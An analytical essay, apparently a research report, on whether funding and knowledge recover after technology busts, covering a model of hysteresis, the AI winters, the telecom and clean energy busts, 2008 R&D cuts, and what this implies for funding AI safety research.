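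A field that started in the low state can still end up lower if the bust causes scarring. If damaged reputations and the loss of experienced people weaken the feedback by a tenth, and outside money returns to 0.06, investment settles at about 0.14 instead of 0.15. The loss is only 5 percent because a market in the low state gets little from feedback anyway. The next boom is affected more: it needs outside money of 0.096 to start, instead of 0.083, and collapses once outside money falls below 0.088, instead of 0.047. Losing funders reduces investment more immediately. If some leave for good and outside money recovers only to 0.05, investment stays about 23 percent below its pre-boom level, even with the feedback intact. For a field in the low state, then, keeping committed funders matters more at first than sustaining the boom's enthusiasm.

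This model can include a subsidy like those in Costa Lima and colleagues' model. If a funder adds 0.03 whenever investment is below 0.7, total outside money rises to 0.09, which is too high for the low state to exist, so investment slowly climbs. Once investment passes 0.7, the funder can stop, and investment continues to 1.12 without the extra money. A temporary rescue therefore has a permanent effect, but only if it is large enough. Adding 0.02 would bring the total to 0.08, just under the threshold. Investment would then rise to about 0.26, stay there while the extra money lasted, and drop back when it ended.

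### What data could show

Golo, Brée and colleagues (*Too dynamic to fail*, 2015) made one of the few attempts to test Minsky's theory on individual firms. They used the accounts of between 470,000 and 604,000 Italian companies a year from 2002 to 2009, and counted a company as Ponzi if its earnings didn't cover its financing costs. The Ponzi share was between 15 and 18 percent until 2007, then rose to 19 percent in 2008 and 22 percent in 2009. It was still rising after the central bank cut interest rates.

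That last fact may not be a sign of hysteresis, because customers had also cut their orders in the recession, and cheaper loans restored only one of the conditions that firms needed. The data end in 2009, which is too early to distinguish a slow recovery from no recovery.

*Minsky financial instability, interscale feedback, percolation and Marshall-Walras disequilibrium* (Solomon and Golo, 2018) describes the feedback loop that Golo and colleagues were testing. Banks raise interest rates when more of their borrowers are in trouble, and higher rates put more borrowers in trouble. When firms can also drag down their trading partners, the model has more than one equilibrium, so two stable states are possible in principle. In the Italian data, this contagion appeared only late in the crisis. Among 387 manufacturing suppliers that were sound in 2007, those with more than about 15 percent Ponzi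 customers were more likely to stop being sound the next year, but the differences were small. Suppliers that found new customers mostly avoided this decline.

Golo and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their data confirm the theory "in all its aspects". Their model closely reproduced actual interest rates, but they had refitted one of its coefficients to those same rates every year. In the crisis part of the model, whether a disturbance grows or dies away depends on whether the product of two coefficients is above or below 1, and their estimates of that product all lay between 0.992 and 1.009. The data also give little support to the claim that calm periods make debt more fragile. From 2002 to 2006, the share of hedge companies rose from 49 to 53 percent, while the Ponzi share fell from 18 to 15 percent. On this evidence, borrowers became safer before the crisis,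 though four years of calm may be too short for Minsky's process to show.

Fitting a model to past share prices would be even weaker evidence. Lamba notes that many models of interacting investors, some incompatible with one another, reproduce the typical pattern of calm periods and sudden large moves. A boom and a crash could come from a cycle, from herding, from two stable states, or from a market with one stable state that responds steeply to outside conditions. In the worked example, if money leaves at a rate of 0.70, there is never more than one stable level of investment. Yet raising outside money by about a fifth, from 0.14 to 0.17, more than doubles investment, and cutting it back reverses the whole change. On a price chart, this would be hard to tell from a jump between two stable states.

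Ecologists have argued over the same problem for decades. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) reviews cases such as shallow lakes, which can be clear and full of plants or cloudy with algae. The plants keep the water clear by holding down the sediment, and the algae keep it cloudy by shading out the plants. A sudden switch doesn't prove that both states are stable, because an outside disturbance could have caused it, or the new state could be a long transition that later ends. Convincing evidence would be an experiment in which different starting points led to different lasting states under identical conditions. To show hysteresis, researchers would also have to change the conditions, then reverse the change, and find that the lake returned by a different path. The debate continues even for lakes, which are numerous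 and which researchers can manipulate.

The models also leave out most of what is particular to AI. Keen's model describes a closed economy that produces a single good, in which households consume whatever firms don't invest. In Lamba's model, investors trade an existing asset and never fund a new company. The worked example treats investment as a single quantity with fixed feedback, but research continues through a bust and could change that feedback. Cheaper chips or a useful new product could strengthen it enough to remove the low state, and a disappointing technology could remove the high one, so after several years of slump the two levels from the boom might no longer exist.

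## Did AI funding recover after the cuts of the 1970s and 1980s?

Most accounts describe two AI winters, periods of reduced funding and interest, from roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993. Funding recovered after both, but for new reasons, and much of the new money went to different methods and institutions. This makes it hard to tell whether the cuts had lasting effects (hysteresis).

### The cuts of 1966 to 1976

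Early American AI research relied on military money. From 1962, most of that money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, a Department of Defense agency that later became DARPA. It favoured a few places, mainly MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). The sums were small by later standards. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, MIT's Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million yearly budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

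Machine translation lost its funding first. The CIA, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense had set up ALPAC, a committee of scientists, to review the area's progress. After ALPAC published a damning report in 1966, American support dried up. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column in *Communications of the ACM*, the historian Thomas Haigh gives this as an example of how hazardous it was to rely on a handful of funders.

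In November 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Department of Defense from funding basic research without a "direct and apparent" use in a specific military function. Haigh dates a similar restriction on DARPA itself to 1973. Some military support for basic research fell quickly, but the National Research Council found that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". Those laboratories did lose freedom, because DARPA now wanted interim reports and tangible results.

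Robotics funding did worse. After the British mathematician James Lighthill published a critical survey of AI in 1973, the Department of Defense set up a panel to assess DARPA's programme. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular. AI researchers disagreed about how much Lighthill's report contributed to this. Saul Amarel, for one, said it "didn't affect this country".

The clearest American cut was in speech recognition. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to its Speech Understanding Research programme, and planned to follow it with another five years. The goal was a system that could recognise about 1,000 different words when a small group of speakers used it somewhere without background noise. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest and may have exceeded the goal, but nobody had fully settled beforehand how to test the systems. Some DARPA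 managers concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency did not fund the second five years.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh argues the 1970s had no general AI winter. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Mentions of AI in English-language books also rose through the decade. Haigh thinks any slowdown hit the elite laboratories hardest, and that researchers there shaped how people in the field remember the period because they gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

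These figures measure interest rather than funding, though, since a student could join SIGART without a grant. If total funding had stayed flat while membership grew this much, funding per member would have fallen by nearly two-thirds. SIGART may also have grown simply because computer science did. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column in the same series, Haigh reports that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 in 1980–81. At a steady rate, that is growth by a factor of 2.5 every five years, close to SIGART's 2.8.

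The National Research Council's finding about the top laboratories supports Haigh's argument better than his own membership figures do, because it concerns money. If DARPA's support barely fell even at the places that complained most, a general collapse is unlikely. But the Council's yearly federal totals begin only in 1984, so they can't show whether funding collapsed before then. Machine translation, speech recognition and SRI's robotics did lose funding. Since a general AI winter may not have happened, these smaller cuts are better cases for testing whether cuts have lasting effects on funding.

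Researchers who lost funding could also stay in AI by moving to another part of the field. Peter Hart worked on SRI's robot project until its money ran out, then turned to expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. He later ran an AI laboratory for the oil services company Schlumberger and in 1983 co-founded a company.

### Britain from Lighthill to Alvey

Britain had one main public funder of university science, the Science Research Council, so a single judgement could do more damage there. According to John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council's head, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill to survey the field to help the council decide on requests for AI funding. Lighthill had no background in AI. He spent 39 days on the *Lighthill Report* (1973), in which he promised only to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of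 reading and discussion.

Lighthill approved of work on industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain. He dismissed the research between them, which aimed at a general science of machine intelligence and included much of the work on robots. Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre, specialised in this research. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows from Lighthill's papers that the council had steered this apparently independent report from the start. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) agrees but adds that Lighthill's conclusions were clear, however much the steering mattered. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing Michie's funding.

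None of these accounts gives yearly sums for British AI, so the depth of the cut is uncertain. Lighthill denied that it had done harm. In a letter of November 1982 he claimed that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines, though he had an obvious interest in believing this. But a month earlier Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had reviewed British AI research and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had published a comment in 1973 agreeing with the main conclusions of Lighthill's report, so he was not a longstanding opponent of it.

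Large-scale support returned about ten years after the Lighthill report with the Alvey Programme, a government initiative in advanced computing. Haigh links the programme to Japan's new ambitions in the field and to a belief among politicians that computing would soon matter more to national success than traditional manufacturing. Neither had much to do with Lighthill's objections, which he had not withdrawn. British AI therefore recovered because the government had a new reason to fund it. Hysteresis would imply that the field would have stayed small without that reason, but there is no evidence for or against this in the British case.

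### The boom of the 1980s

Expert systems gave AI researchers a product to sell. Specialists interviewed human experts and turned their knowledge into a few hundred rules for a program to apply. The best-known example, XCON, turned customers' computer orders into manufacturing plans at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and MIT alone produced two companies that sold Lisp machines. These were expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI.

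Fear of Japanese competition brought public money into American AI. The Japanese government's Fifth Generation Project aimed, among other things, to build computers that people could use in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems, campaigned to present it as an economic threat that only massive American investment could counter. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. The agency promised Congress direct military uses, including a self-driving vehicle for the Army and an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots. About 60 percent of the money went to industry.

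The National Research Council's figures show how quickly federal AI funding grew. They are in millions of dollars and not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | All federal AI research | Excluding Strategic Computing | DARPA basic AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 105.6 | 56.6 | 21.6 |
| 1985 | 157.1 | 94.1 | 34.1 |
| 1986 | 252 | 136 | 41 |
| 1987 | 257 | 165 | 44 |
| 1988 | 274 | 159 | 36 |

Strategic Computing accounted for less than half of federal AI funding in every year. Even without it, federal funding nearly tripled in four years, so the boom did not depend on one programme. But most of the new money was for applied research, which made it easy for Congress and the military to see whether researchers had built the promised machines.

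### The bust after 1987

The Lisp machine market began to collapse in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations, especially from Sun Microsystems, could do the same work. Expert systems lasted longer but disappointed many of the companies that bought them. They were meant to replace scarce experts, but maintaining them required new ones. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems, which few other companies could afford. Arqué-Castells and Mohnen similarly found that the cost of continuing research was a bigger obstacle for the Spanish firms they studied than the cost of starting it.

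At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle. In a history of Strategic Computing that Haigh quotes, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman wrote that the agency's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to high-performance computing. Federal AI funding still rose in 1988, as the table shows. DARPA's funding for basic AI research fell by 18 percent that year, but civilian agencies increased theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million. Federal funding evidently reacted more slowly than the market did.

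The decline continued into the 1990s. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. In *Between the Booms*, Haigh writes that investors stopped funding AI start-ups and that research grants became harder to get, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdocs. But he found no evidence that established AI professors left in large numbers or that universities dropped their AI courses.

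The slump was not worldwide, as AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. The main American AI society, AAAI, founded in 1979, also survived the slump. Buchanan (2005), its treasurer from 1986 to 1992, recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that crowded conferences and trade shows during the boom had earned it a substantial income, which he worked to have professionally invested. Few of the start-ups that had exhibited at those trade shows had comparable savings.

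### How long did recovery take?

No single series covers the whole period. The table puts together the available ones.

| Measure | High point | Low point | Earlier level returned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA speech recognition | $3 million a year, from 1971 | No large programme between the mid-1970s and 1984 | Large-scale funding from 1984 | National Research Council |
| SIGART membership | Still rising in 1978 | No fall in the 1970s | Does not apply | Haigh |
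| Federal AI funding | $274 million in 1988, when the series ends | Unknown | Unknown | National Research Council |
| DARPA information sciences | $35 million in 1991 | $22 million in 1996, when the figures end | Unknown | National Research Council |
| AI conference attendance | 1986 | About 1999 | Early 2010s | Haigh |
| Mentions of AI in books | Late 1980s | Still falling in 2010 | After 2010 | Haigh |

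Conference attendance is the only data series that shows a peak, a trough and a return to the peak, and the full cycle took about 25 years. Recovery to the pre-boom level would have required less growth. Attendance may have regained its 1980 level, for example, much earlier, or never fallen below it.

Federal AI funding probably didn't fall below its 1984 level after 1988, which would have taken a drop of more than 60 percent, but DARPA's AI spending may have done so after inflation. DARPA spent $77.6 million on AI in 1984 and $187 million in 1988. For 1995, the National Research Council gives about $60 million for DARPA's main applied programme in intelligent systems and software. The information sciences budget probably added between $22 million and $35 million, for a total of $82 million to $95 million. Prices had risen by nearly half since 1984, so this bought 16 to 28 percent less than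 DARPA's AI money had bought then.

The comparison is rough because both 1995 budgets covered some work that wasn't AI, and DARPA also funded AI in other programmes. 1984 is also a late baseline, since Strategic Computing had already begun. Even so, this is the closest example in these records of a major funder's AI spending being below an earlier level several years after a bust.

### Did the original conditions come back?

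A long slump in AI funding counts as hysteresis only if the conditions that had supported it returned and the money did not.

Speech recognition is the closest to a clear example of funding recovering after a cut, because the same agency, DARPA, cut the work and later resumed it with many of the same institutions. But by 1984, Strategic Computing had given DARPA a large new budget and a military purpose for the research. DARPA's managers also now agreed with researchers in advance on how to test the systems, which removed the problem that had ended the earlier programme. The Mansfield Amendment's demand for military relevance remained, but DARPA found a way to fund AI under it, and the emphasis on relevance eventually brought in more money than before.

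Some researchers had also continued their work in industry. James and Janet Baker worked on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon under the first programme, then moved to IBM in 1975 and to a subsidiary of Exxon in 1979. Exxon left the business less than three years later, and in 1982 the Bakers founded their own company, Dragon Systems, which won its first DARPA contract in 1986. Restarting the work therefore cost less (a lower k, the entry cost in Dixit's model) than it would have if the Bakers and others had left for other careers.

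After the 1980s bust, the main reasons for funding AI disappeared. Expert systems had disappointed their buyers, and Congress had seen the promised autonomous vehicle fail. These conditions would be expected to keep funding low with or without hysteresis.

AI's practical success recovered in the 1990s while the field was still out of favour. In 1996 a manufacturer built neural networks from Bell Labs into machines that read bank cheques, and in 1997 Dragon and IBM both began selling software that transcribed continuous speech. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though changes in patent rules contributed. If practical success drew money to AI in the 1980s, the continued fall in conference attendance in the late 1990s looks like hysteresis, because AI had more practical success by then.

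However, much of this work was no longer called AI. DARPA had counted speech recognition as AI in the 1970s, but IBM never did. If speech recognition work moved from DARPA funding to IBM, recorded AI funding would fall even if nobody lost a job. Investors in the late 1990s could also put their money into internet companies, so AI's appeal relative to other investments may not have recovered at all. The evidence fits relabelling and competition for money at least as well as it fits two thresholds.

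The larger recovery came with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, easily won a major image recognition contest, and a new investment boom followed. This success depended on cheap parallel processors and large amounts of data that nobody had in 1986.

Attendance at AI conferences had begun to recover before AlexNet in 2012. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* reports that attendance at six large conferences grew 21 percent a year from 2011 to 2018, when it reached 27,396. That implies roughly 7,000 attendees in 2011, so some of the recovery seems to have been slow and to have needed no dramatic breakthrough. But two general conferences had dominated the field in the 1980s, and by the 2010s it had spread over about a dozen, many of them in areas such as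 computer vision and neural networks. How complete the recovery looks depends on whether the newer conferences are counted.

### Which research came back?

At a 1984 conference panel on possible "dark ages" ahead, Yale professor Drew McDermott described a future in which AI money vanished and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." This largely happened. Companies sold rule-based programs as "business logic" in the 1990s, and similar rules became central to network security. Grosz (2005) recalls in *Whither AI* that between 1993 and 1995 researchers still had to work out how to explain what the field was for.

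Other research never returned in its old form. No later boom revived Lisp machines. Machine translation regained support, including a DARPA contract for Dragon in 1991, but by then IBM had achieved striking results by training statistical models on large collections of text. By about 1992, such methods were displacing grammars written by hand. A researcher who wrote translation rules in the 1960s would have found funding for machine translation 25 years later, but not for expertise in writing rules.

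That may have been the right outcome. If funders stay away from a method because a better one has replaced it, the loss is permanent but not a market failure, and it would be a mistake to measure it as hysteresis.

Funders and researchers badly misjudged neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an influential book on the limits of simple networks, and by the 1980s the standard AI textbooks either ignored the approach or dismissed it in a sentence or two. Psychologists, engineers and physicists continued to work on it. Hinton had trained in AI at Edinburgh, but he built his research group in Toronto, and other leading groups formed in Montreal, New York and Lugano. When AI funding returned, much of the necessary expertise was therefore outside the laboratories that had dominated the earlier booms. Even in 2011, few machine learning specialists were interested when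 the organisers of the main European AI conference invited them to help select papers.

### What carries over to safety research

AI safety hardly existed as a funded field during either AI winter, so the best historical comparison is AI research itself. That comparison is partly reassuring, because AI research survived even the deeper slump. Universities kept teaching AI, companies kept some of their AI specialists, and researchers found other sponsors for useful work.

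Safety research could count on only part of this. Some of it could continue as computer security or product testing, much as expert systems continued as business logic. Research with no commercial use, such as work on whether future systems might deceive the people who train them, has fewer fields that could absorb it. IBM and Exxon paid the Bakers because they hoped to sell speech recognition. It is hard to think of a company with a similar reason to fund a team studying a danger that most people had stopped believing in. Few safety researchers have tenure, which protected AI professors in the 1990s.

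AI safety today, like early AI, depends on a few funders. Haigh lists three reasons why early AI was so vulnerable to changes of mind in government: a handful of laboratories received most of the money, their computers were expensive, and they had no product that would attract other sponsors. A nonprofit safety group today can rent its computers, but the other two reasons apply to it fairly well. In Britain, a funder that already had doubts acted on them after a single critical report by an outsider. A safety field with several independent funders would be harder to close down, even if its total budget were no larger.

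Speech recognition, statistical translation and neural networks all improved in the 1990s, while the public and most investors had lost interest in AI, and the field was ready to grow quickly when funding returned. Safety research that shrank during such a slump would have further to catch up, even if its funding recovered at the same rate as AI's. A smaller safety field might be adequate for much of a twenty-year slump if AI progress stopped for that long.

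## What happened to research spending after other technology busts?

Records of AI funding in the 1970s and 1980s are too incomplete to show how far it fell or for how long. Economists have better figures for the 2000 telecommunications bust and the collapse of clean energy investment after 2008. The 2008 financial crisis is even more useful because American companies reported research spending separately from product development spending.

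### Telecommunications after 2000

The American telecommunications boom began in 1997 and became a bust in 2000. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, attribute both to changes in technology and regulation, which made the industry's future so hard to predict that forecasts were badly wrong. A 1996 law had increased competition in local telephone service, while fibre optics, digital wireless networks and dial-up internet were advancing quickly.

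In the telecom bust, capital investment fell by half. Noam (2006) reports that the industry had accumulated more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide and lost $4 trillion in stock market value. Telecom equipment makers collapsed, and telecom R&D "withered". The industry stabilised in 2004 and recovered somewhat, but not to its boom-year level. American business investment in information technology as a whole recovered sooner. Adjusted for inflation, it fell by nearly 11 percent in 2001 and grew by 21 percent in 2003.

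Some of the best-known failures were satellite companies. According to the research firm Caslon, Iridium invested around $6 billion in its satellites, launched its service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1999. Three rivals later failed too. McLeodUSA, a telephone company worth more than $5 billion before the bust, was in bankruptcy in 2002 and again in 2005.

Private investors bought Iridium for $25 million, less than half a percent of what the system had cost. In terms of Dixit's model, the bust had almost eliminated the entry cost for the next owner. O'Trakoun (2025) points out in *Seeing Double* that demand eventually caught up with the industry's excess capacity, so the money spent on networks was not wasted. The original investors still lost their money. Unlike a research team that breaks up, fibre in the ground stays usable for years at little cost, so the later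 use of the networks is weak evidence of what happened to the research.

O'Trakoun compares the first ten quarters of the telecom and AI booms. Equipment investment grew similarly in both, but data centre construction nearly tripled between late 2022 and mid-2025, while construction of telecom facilities grew by only 8 percent between early 1995 and mid-1997. O'Trakoun leaves open whether the AI boom will end as the telecom boom did.

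### Clean energy after 2008

Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, increased their investment in clean energy start-ups from hundreds of millions of dollars in earlier years to $1.75 billion in 2006 and more than $5 billion in 2008. Their investment fell to $2 billion by 2013 and stayed there for the next few years. Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016), in *Venture Capital and Cleantech*, estimate that the funds spent $25 billion between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it. Entrepreneurs founded 75 clean energy companies in 2007 but only 24 in 2013.

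Investment in 2013 was at least 60 percent below its peak. Even at this low point, it was about the same after inflation as in 2006, which was already a boom year, and well above its 2005 level. The number of companies getting a first major round of funding also fell sharply but stayed above its 2006 level. It was 16 in 2006 and over 100 in 2008, according to a summary of the study published through the Clean Energy Trust, and about 25 a year after 2009.

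Investors retreated partly because of what they had learned. Before the boom, they had few results to judge clean energy by. Afterwards they could see that more than 90 percent of the companies funded after 2007 had failed to return the initial investment. Companies developing new materials or chemical processes returned about a sixth of the money invested, and companies that combined existing hardware in new ways returned 5 percent. An investor who knew this might have stayed away even if energy prices had gone back to their 2008 level. That would fit the definition of hysteresis without sunk costs, because the investor's experience would have changed. But the lower level of investment would then be a correction, and there would be no reason to want the old level back.

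*The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy* (van den Heuvel and Popp, 2022) offers a different explanation, based on data about nearly 150,000 American start-ups. Gaddy and colleagues had blamed the large sums and long waits that new energy hardware requires. If they were right, energy companies selling software should have done better, and in Gaddy and colleagues' data such companies returned about three and a half times the money invested. But van den Heuvel and Popp found that digital energy start-ups had been no more successful than other energy start-ups. Gaddy and colleagues' result may have owed a lot to a few big successes such as Nest, a thermostat company that Google bought for $3.2 billion.

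Van den Heuvel and Popp think the main problem was weak demand for clean energy. They tested this using the January 2010 Senate election in which a Republican unexpectedly won the late Ted Kennedy's seat. The result made it very difficult to pass a climate bill that would have raised demand for clean energy, and investors became significantly less willing to fund clean energy start-ups. If low expected demand caused the long slump, the slump lasted because demand stayed low, not because of hysteresis.

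Venture funding for energy technologies later recovered, growing more than sixfold between 2015 and 2022, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Promising new technologies face market uncertainty in pivotal moment*. The consultancy Oliver Wyman estimates in *Nuclear and storage top venture capital energy picks* that it reached $24.5 billion in 2025, around 3.5 times its 2020 level. That implies about $7 billion in 2020, compared with a 2008 peak of about $6 billion in 2020 prices. The 2008 and 2020 figures don't cover exactly the same companies, but this rough comparison suggests that investment took about twelve years to regain its 2008 peak and then rose far above it.

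When venture capital returned to clean energy, it went to different areas. Electric vehicles regained their earlier share of venture deals by about 2021, while the rest of clean energy, which had received more than 8 percent of deals in 2008, received around 3 percent between 2016 and 2020. By 2025 a third of energy venture capital was going to areas such as nuclear fusion, critical minerals and new kinds of geothermal power, which had attracted less than 5 percent in 2015–2019. The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) also records that energy venture capital fell three years in a row after 2022. One reason for the latest fall is that large general funds have moved from energy to AI, which took almost 30 percent of all venture capital in 2025. Some energy start-ups might therefore gain from an AI bust.

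Government spending on energy research, as a share of GDP, has stayed below its peak for much longer. After the oil shocks of the 1970s it rose to 0.1 percent in the IEA's member countries, the highest figure the IEA has on record, and it is now about half that. Some of the old motives for spending have returned without bringing the share back to its peak. American petrol prices roughly quadrupled between 1998 and 2008, and in the IEA's latest survey 80 percent of experts put energy security among the top three reasons for innovation. The lower share is not clear evidence of hysteresis, because governments may mainly have lost interest in nuclear power, which received three-fifths of the money in the 1980s. These countries' economies have also more than doubled since then, so half the old share is at least as much money after inflation.

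### Which part of R&D did companies cut in 2008?

The US Census Bureau asks companies to divide their R&D spending into basic research, applied research and development. Research looks for new knowledge, and development uses existing knowledge to make new or better products. Development accounted for 74 percent of the total in 2007. *Research and/or Development?* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2024) used the answers of about 1,100 public companies to find out which kind of spending falls when money is short.

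Companies usually borrow for several years at a time, and some happened to have large repayments due in 2008, when new loans were scarce and expensive. Mezzanotti and Simcoe used this coincidence in timing to study how debt affected R&D. For each company, they divided the long-term debt due within a year by its cash and other liquid assets. A company with $60 million due and $100 million in cash scores 0.6, and one with $10 million due and the same cash scores 0.1. The difference of 0.5 is about one standard deviation. They compared companies in the same narrow industry and accounted for how much R&D each had planned to do in 2008. Otherwise, a fall in demand for an industry's products, or cuts a company had already planned, could have looked like an effect of the debt.

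Companies cut R&D by about 8 percent relative to their peers for each standard deviation of extra exposure. Research fell by 14 percent, while development fell by an estimated 1.5 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Labour costs accounted for about two-thirds of the savings, and companies employed fewer scientists and engineers. The cuts came mostly from companies that were financially weak before the crisis, while those with more slack absorbed the shock without reducing R&D.

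In 2009 the exposed companies' R&D grew no faster than that of their peers, so the gap that had opened in 2008 remained. The exposed companies seem to have partly caught up in 2010 and fallen back in 2011, but by then some had dropped out of the surveys. Mezzanotti and Simcoe do not rule out a later rebound. The lost research also affected the exposed companies' patents. Over the next three to five years, the number of patents did not fall significantly, but the patents received 16 to 19 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less useful to others.

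Competition seems to be part of the reason companies cut research but spared development. In an earlier, 2023 version of their study, Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that a company's research spending depended on its own debts, while its development spending fell when companies with similar technology were in trouble. This suggests that companies protect development to keep up with rivals, and protect it a little less when those rivals are weak. Some companies may also have found research easier to cut because they could turn to outside partners. Companies that already paid others to do some of their R&D did cut research more, but those without such partners also made large cuts. The time research takes to pay off doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the estimated cut to applied research was about 50 percent larger than the cut to basic research, which usually takes longer to pay off.

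### Is safety work more like research or development?

No one has made this comparison for safety teams inside AI companies, so any parallel is inference. Some of their work resembles development. A company needs misuse tests and filters for dangerous requests before it can release a new model, and its competitors are doing the same work. Other work is closer to research. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers, produces general knowledge that may not help the company for years, and universities and nonprofits also do it. If AI companies behaved like the companies in the Census data, they would cut research such as interpretability first and might hardly reduce testing and filtering.

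Safety research and product research overlap. A method for making models follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also improves the product, so a company in a close race has a reason to keep it. The type of industry may matter too. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found little effect in life sciences and chemicals. The cuts came from information technology, which includes AI companies, and from the remaining industries.

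If the parallel holds, a company could cut safety research without much change in its total safety budget. Suppose a quarter of its safety spending goes to research and the rest to testing and filters, roughly the split between research and development in American industry. A 14 percent cut to research would reduce the total by only 3.5 percent, and a small increase in spending on testing would offset it. Detecting a lasting loss would therefore require knowing what the safety teams worked on as well as what they cost.

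The evidence from 2008 also comes from a credit crisis, when companies cut research because they had to repay debts and could not easily borrow. A fall in AI share prices would not put the same pressure on a company with plenty of cash and no loans coming due, though it could still change the company's plans.

### How knowledge can stay behind after spending recovers

In the simplest economic models of research, the growth rate of knowledge depends on how much research people are doing at the time:

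g(t + 1) = h(R(t))

Here R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and g is the growth rate of knowledge in the following period. If effort falls for a while and then returns to normal, the growth rate returns to normal too. But nothing in the equation makes up for the discoveries missed in the meantime.

Suppose a field's knowledge grows by 4 percent a year at normal effort and by 2 percent at half effort. After three years at half effort, the field has grown by 6.1 percent instead of 12.5 percent, which leaves it 5.7 percent below its old trend. If funding then returns to normal, the field is still that far below trend ten or thirty years later, about a year and a half behind where it would have been. By then its funding could have passed its old peak, and someone looking only at budgets would see a complete recovery.

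Massari and Shadmani (2025), in *Business cycles, R&D, and hysteresis*, looked for this pattern in American data from 1949 to 2019. They used productivity, or how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, as an indirect measure of knowledge. They estimated that when a downturn unexpectedly raises unemployment to 1 percentage point above its average, private R&D growth stays below trend for nearly two years, and productivity falls to about 1.3 percent below its earlier path and stays there. They put the productivity loss from 2008 to 2015 at about 6 percent, and the gain from the late-1960s boom at about 7.5 percent by the mid-1970s.

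In their theory, research effort recovers fully, but spending in dollars does not quite return to trend because researchers' wages follow productivity, which is now lower. A field could therefore have as many researchers as it would have had without the bust, even with spending slightly below trend. The lower spending would result from the lost knowledge, and regaining that knowledge would take more funding than before.

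These estimates are less precise than they look. Massari and Shadmani assume that upturns and downturns have equal and opposite effects and that the economy responded the same way for seventy years. They also find that most changes in productivity had nothing to do with the business cycle, and that productivity growth was already slowing in 2004. Still, a very different method gives a similar answer for the period after 2008. *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, by Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues, uses a model of the whole economy. Productivity fell 8 percentage points behind its trend between 2005 and 2015, and the paper attributes about 6 of those points to the slump. Its model counts slower adoption of existing technologies as well as lost research.

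Evidence from individual companies supports the link between lost investment and lost growth. De Ridder (2016), in *Investment in Productivity and the Long-Run Effect of Financial Crises on Output*, studied 522 American companies that did 58 percent of the country's industrial R&D. Companies that depended on banks hit hard by the crisis, or had loans to renew at the wrong time, cut their investment in R&D and other ways of raising productivity. For every percentage point by which a company reduced this investment relative to its size, its output grew 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly between 2010 and 2014. The effect became clear only from 2013, about three years after the cuts would have begun to matter. De Ridder estimates that American GDP would have been at least 3.2 percent higher by 2014 if companies had kept this investment at its earlier rate. That would explain roughly a third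 of the gap between GDP and its pre-crisis trend, which was about 10 percent. The estimate leaves out start-ups and any gain to stronger companies from the weakness of others.

The loss is permanent if new discoveries come in proportion to what researchers already know, but that may not be true of every field. Suppose instead that the field in the example starts with 100 units of knowledge and adds 4 units a year at normal effort and 2 at half effort. After the three bad years it stays 6 units behind, but this gap is only 4.3 percent of the trend level after ten years and 2.7 percent after thirty. De Ridder cites evidence that each step in productivity growth takes more research effort than it used to, which suggests that the truth is between the two cases.

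Extra effort can also close the gap. In the first version of the example, three years at one and a half times normal effort, with growth of 6 percent a year, would bring the field almost exactly back to trend. If funding overshot after a bust, as it did in energy, it might therefore repair damage that a return to normal funding would not, provided there were enough trained people to use the money. Whether a year and a half's delay in safety research did any harm would depend on how much the same bust had delayed AI itself.

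### The cases against three benchmarks

The table compares research spending after each bust with its peak, its pre-boom trend and its pre-boom level. Cases without steady growth before the boom have no trend to compare against. The selection probably overstates how often spending recovers, because people keep collecting data on technologies that remain important but seldom on those that investors abandoned for good, such as the Lisp machine.

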